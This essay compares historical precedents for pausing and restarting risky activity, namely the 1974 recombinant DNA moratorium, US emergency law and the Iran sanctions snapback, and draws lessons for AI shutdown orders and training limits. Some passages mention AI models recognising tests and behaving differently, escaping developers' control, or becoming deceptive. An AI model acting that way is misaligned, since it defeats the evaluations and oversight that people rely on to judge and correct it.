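Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

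The eleven signatories had no evidence that such experiments had harmed anyone, but nobody could rule out the danger. They asked for the moratorium to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". The letter had no legal force, but scientists seem to have complied.

The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). About 140 people attended, most of them biologists. They agreed that most experiments could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that a few should still wait.

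| Date | Step | Who decided | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Moratorium on two kinds of experiment | Eleven scientists | Nobody could rule out harm |
| February 1975 | Most work may resume with precautions | Asilomar participants | Plans for bacteria that would die outside the laboratory |
| June 1976 | Rules for federally funded laboratories; six kinds of experiment banned | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Experts' estimates of risk |
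| December 1978 | Weaker precautions for many experiments | NIH and the health secretary | Reviews by infectious-disease specialists |
| January 1980 | Lowest precautions for most work with a standard strain of *E. coli* | NIH | Tests on mice |
| April 1982 | Case-by-case review replaces the bans | NIH | Years of work without a known accident |

The Asilomar conference ended the moratorium because a safeguard now seemed possible, though no measurement had shown that the danger was small. The biologist Sydney Brenner and others proposed using bacteria too weakened to survive outside a laboratory, which would make an escape less serious. In 1976 the NIH combined this with four levels of physical precautions, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms.

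Better evidence came after work had resumed. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a cause of epidemics. The same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot remove, so a stray animal gene was less likely to work inside a bacterium. NIH scientists then tested the original fear directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The altered bacteria were far less able to cause infection than the virus itself.

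The NIH rules are probably the best example of a precaution that loosened as its designers intended. The NIH relaxed them in stages, mostly for stated scientific reasons, and kept the committee that could have tightened them. But no serious accident occurred, so nobody knows whether the NIH would have restored strict rules over the objections of the scientists it funded.

### Scientists judging their own case

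Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared Asilomar to arsonists forming their own fire brigade. Several signatories of the 1974 letter worked on recombinant DNA themselves. Within months, Stanford University applied for a patent on a method that two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to sell products made with it. The NIH also funded much of the research it was regulating.

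Enforcement depended heavily on trust. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved piece. The NIH had not discovered the breach on its own. The rules did not bind private companies, though many promised to follow them.

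The scientists could fairly say that hardly anyone else understood the experiments, and that they had raised the alarm when they could have kept quiet. One signatory, James Watson, later called the moratorium a mistake because it had treated an imaginary danger as real. But a good outcome does not show that the procedure was sound, because the scientists would have been under the same pressure to resume if the bacteria had been dangerous.

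Two reforms reduced the conflict of interest. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to study them. After months of hearings, the board agreed to let the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, required at least a fifth of the NIH's advisory committee to have expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* notes that the meeting's wider meaning remains controversial.

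The Cambridge board is the easiest part of this history to apply to AI, because it suggests that people without a stake can judge technical evidence if they have time and good witnesses. The staged restart also applies. Biologists worked under precautions and learned from that work that their fears were exaggerated. AI developers could similarly produce evidence about control by training models within strict limits.

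The 1974 moratorium is a poor guide to whether AI companies would observe one. Most of the laboratories concerned depended on public grants and had no products to sell, so a delay of seven months mainly postponed publications. AI developers are perhaps as few, but they answer to investors and compete across borders. The NIH took almost six years to relax its rules, and a standard strain of *E. coli* remained much the same throughout, whereas a frontier model may be obsolete before anyone finishes studying it.

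The danger from bacteria was also easier to measure than the danger from AI. A bacterium's ability to infect mice does not depend on whether it is being tested, but Anthropic's risk report warns that AI models may recognise tests and behave differently in them. Researchers would need an AI test as hard to fool as the mouse experiment before they could copy the NIH's later steps with the same confidence.

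### How Congress meant to end emergencies

By declaring a national emergency, a US president activates powers that Congress has already written into other laws. A Senate committee counted about 470 such provisions in 1973, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021). The senators had set out to study the effects of ending the only emergency they knew about, which President Truman had declared in 1950 during the Korean War. They found that four emergencies were in force, including one that President Nixon had declared over a postal strike.

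Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet by a government watchdog, lists its three main safeguards:

1. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.
2. Congress can end an emergency at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign.
3. Every six months, each chamber meets to consider whether the emergency should end.

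Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves" to confront each emergency, but the Act has no penalty for skipping the review. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found that one Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1979–80. After those reviews, it found no public record of Congress or its committees meeting to discuss ending an emergency until 2005–06.

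The concurrent resolution disappeared for a different reason, the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, remain in the United States. The House of Representatives cancelled that decision by its own vote, under a law much like the Emergencies Act. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Concurrent resolutions don't go to the president, so they could no longer be used to end emergencies. In 1985 Congress replaced them with joint resolutions, which the president can veto.

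Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that it made little practical difference because Congress and the president would reach "the same point of impasse" either way if they disagreed. But under the original Act, a simple majority in each chamber would have ended the emergency, so there would have been no impasse. After the change, a president who wants to keep an emergency in place needs the support of only 34 senators, or 146 of the 435 representatives, to prevent an override.

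In 2019 Congress voted twice to end an emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. The first override attempt got 248 votes to 181 in the House, 38 short of the two-thirds it needed. Members had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency by February 2025, and only one became law. President Biden signed it in April 2023, ending the Covid-19 emergency.

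### Emergencies that outlast their causes

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Its notes show 47 still in force, and the status of several others is unclear. The 2009 swine flu declaration, for instance, seems never to have been renewed or formally ended.

President Carter declared the oldest US national emergency still in effect on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981. President Trump renewed the emergency for a 47th year in November 2025 because, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025), relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and the two countries were still implementing their 1981 agreements. A second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, also remains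 in effect.

The one-year limit was a sunset clause, but it has done little because the president who benefits from a power also renews it. The clause did formally work in a few cases. An emergency protecting Russian property connected with nuclear material expired in 2013, but President Obama had already declared a new one protecting the same property. The 1995 Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, but presidents have kept renewing it.

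A president can also use an emergency declaration to get around a sunset clause in another law. Congress several times let the main law behind US export controls expire, and presidents declared emergencies in 1983, 1984, 1990, 1994 and 2001 to keep the controls in force. Congress replaced most of the expired law in 2018, which removed much of the reason for the 2001 emergency, but President Trump still renewed it in August 2025. Any sunset clause for AI powers would have the same weakness unless Congress also stopped officials from continuing the measure under a different law.

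Not every long-lasting emergency is an abuse of power. Most of those on the list support sanctions against foreign governments, companies or criminals, and Congress often wants the sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* notes that lawmakers have repeatedly told presidents to use this power, and that before 2023 they had never tried to end an emergency that relied on it. The targets are mostly foreigners, who have little influence in Congress. An American AI company under a shutdown order would have lawyers, customers and representatives demanding that the order be lifted, so it would probably not last 47 years.

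A shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act could easily last too long, because the Act sets no expiry date. Adding a short time limit would help less than it first appears if the same secretary could renew the order. Requiring new written findings for each renewal would help only if someone read them and could reject them. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that the president renewed an energy emergency in January 2026 without adding any explanation, while his administration was blocking wind projects that would have increased the energy supply. Diamond works for an environmental-law organisation that opposes these policies, but the contradiction is still hard to explain.

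### The tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the US president restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. For almost fifty years, presidents used it mostly for sanctions. In 2025, President Trump used it to impose tariffs on nearly every country, citing drug smuggling and trade deficits as emergencies.

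President Trump could easily adjust the tariffs. In April 2025 he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent, and the next day to 125 per cent. He later lowered some rates and exempted beef, coffee and other products. A measure can therefore be reversible in the narrow sense that the person who controls it can change it at any time, even if no one else can end it.

The tariffs ended with *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 on 20 February 2026 that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a court expects Congress to speak clearly before it hands over a decision of great economic or political importance, and they saw no exception for emergency laws. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary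 interpretation was enough, so the major questions reasoning did not have majority support.

The Court ruled on what the president may do in an emergency but did not decide whether trade deficits were one. A month later, the president renewed the trade-deficit emergency without the tariffs. Diamond explains that courts often refuse to review emergency declarations because they consider them political questions, and that nearly 100 dormant powers require only a declaration. He wants judges to look harder for pretexts, for example by allowing more evidence about officials' real reasons.

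The ruling offers two warnings to drafters of AI statutes. A court might strike down a shutdown of all frontier training if the statute mentioned only running models, even in a real crisis. If Congress wants officials to have that power, it should say so plainly. And where a statute requires only a declaration, a judge may have nothing to enforce. Courts are also slow compared with the technology. Almost eleven months passed between the announcement of the worldwide tariffs and the final ruling, and the government kept collecting the tariffs while it appealed. Importers can at least seek refunds, but a court cannot restore a developer's lost lead.

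### Making each renewal harder

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter sunset clause in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The president could act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then end unless a simple majority in Congress approved it for two or three months, and each further two-month extension would need a larger majority. He took the idea partly from South Africa, whose constitution allows a first extension by simple majority but requires 60 per cent for later ones.

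| Extension | Share needed | House votes, if all 435 vote | Senate votes, if all 100 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | More than half | 218 | 51 |
| Second | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| Third | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Fourth and later | 80% | 348 | 80 |

Under Ackerman's proposal, if the president has two weeks at first and every extension lasts two months, continuing the emergency requires 80 per cent support after six and a half months, so 21 senators can end it. Under present law, 34 senators can keep an emergency going if the president wants it. The proposal therefore shifts the advantage to the side that wants to end the emergency.

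This suits an emergency that fades, such as the fear and confusion after a terrorist attack. It would also suit an order against a single model, because a company can usually repair the fault or replace the model within a few months. If it cannot, the danger should be plain enough to persuade members of both parties to extend the order. A president who used the order to punish a critic would soon need votes from the critic's allies.

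Ackerman's rising threshold is poorly suited to a long halt. The MIRI team's draft agreement might need to last for decades, and the danger it addresses would probably grow as chips and training methods improved. Under Ackerman's rule, 21 senators could end American participation after half a year, however strong the evidence. AI companies would need to win over only that many, which may be easier than persuading a majority. The rule lowers the risk that a power lasts too long but raises the risk that a necessary measure ends too soon. Congress could reasonably apply it to emergency orders, but should debate lasting laws on chips or testing in the ordinary way.

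A new statute could also repeal the rising thresholds. A president and congressional majority working together to entrench themselves might pass one, but they would have to do so openly and probably overcome a Senate filibuster.

A simpler reform would require Congress to approve emergency powers instead of requiring it to stop them. Under the *Article One Act* (2026), a draft published in June by the Office of Rep. Roy, if Congress did not approve an emergency power, the president could not use it for that emergency during the rest of his term. This would restore much of what Congress lost in *Chadha*, because a president cannot veto a refusal to approve. Approval would need only a simple majority, so the reform would protect less than Ackerman's rule against a Congress loyal to the president, but measures that were still needed would be easier to extend.

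### How the Iran snapback reversed the veto

The Security Council faced the opposite problem of making sure that a measure could return. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. In exchange, the Council agreed in Resolution 2231 to lift its sanctions. The Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions.

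The resolution solved this by having the Council vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief instead of whether to end it. Any state that was a party to the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. A permanent member could veto that resolution, but its veto would bring the sanctions back rather than block them.

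The first attempt to use the snapback failed. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it claimed that it could still trigger the return of sanctions because Resolution 2231 named it as a participant. Nearly all the other Security Council members disagreed, including Britain and France, and in practice the sanctions did not return. The snapback was automatic once a participant complained, but someone still had to decide who counted as a participant.

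Britain, France and Germany had strong evidence for the complaint they made on 28 August 2025. The deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent, and international inspectors had found large amounts enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level needed for weapons. The three governments offered to delay if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for this material and resumed talks with Washington, but they did not get an agreement.

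On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the relief, which only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported. Unless members adopted it, the earlier sanctions would return automatically (UN News, 2025). Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, until 18 April 2026 (Security Council Report, *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the "Snapback" of UN Sanctions*, 2025). The proposal failed on 26 September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). The sanctions returned the following evening, at least according to the governments that had voted for them.

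Russia and China deny that the sanctions are valid. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council that the Europeans had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) makes the same argument. It says the procedure allows 35 days to resolve a disagreement and must fail before anyone can trigger the snapback. The Europeans answered that they had started the procedure in January 2020 and that it had resolved nothing. Russia and China also accuse the Europeans of failing to keep their side of the deal after the United States withdrew. In October 2025, they joined Iran in telling the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired.

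The snapback worked as a voting rule, since two permanent members opposed the sanctions and could not stop them. It has worked less well in practice, because each country enforces sanctions on its own territory, and the Council's decision loses much of its force if Russia and China keep trading with Iran as before. The return of sanctions also did not undo what Iran had learned about enrichment since 2015.

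### A snapback for limits on AI training

A snapback that restored a lower limit on training would be easier to enforce than the Iran deal's in one respect, because advanced chips come from few suppliers and are easier to control than Iranian trade. But a rejected complaint would matter far more than it did with Iran if China or the United States were the one rejecting it, since either could keep training frontier models on its own. The agreement would need to settle in advance who may complain and whether they must go through a dispute procedure first. In the Iran case, the three European governments and their opponents were still arguing about the dispute procedure after the deadline had passed.

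Thirty days is also too long if a model has escaped its developers' control. The parties could instead apply the lower limit as soon as someone complained and give the council 30 days to lift it. A false complaint would then do more harm, but the country that made it would also have to stop its own large training runs, whereas the governments that triggered the sanctions on Iran were not their target. Having to stop its own runs would discourage a country from complaining on a pretext, but a country in the lead might also hesitate to report a real danger.

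The complaint should rest on something inspectors can count. Uranium enrichment has an agreed unit and inspectors can take a sample, so the parties argued mostly about procedure instead of whether Iran had passed the limit. For AI, the closest equivalents are the number of chips at a site and the size of a training run. A claim that a rival's model has become deceptive would be much harder to check, and governments would be more likely to believe whichever answer suited them. The lower limit would also stop only new training and would not remove models that developers had already trained, just as sanctions could not remove Iranian scientists' knowledge.

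The snapback, the power to restore UN sanctions on Iran, was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Because a complaint took 30 days to trigger the sanctions, one made after 18 September would have come too late. The Europeans therefore had to restore the sanctions that autumn or lose the ability to do so, which made it harder to wait for further talks. A sunset clause on a power to tighten restrictions can push its holder to use the power before it expires. An AI agreement could avoid this by letting the parties briefly extend the power while they investigate, as long as no single government could keep extending it.
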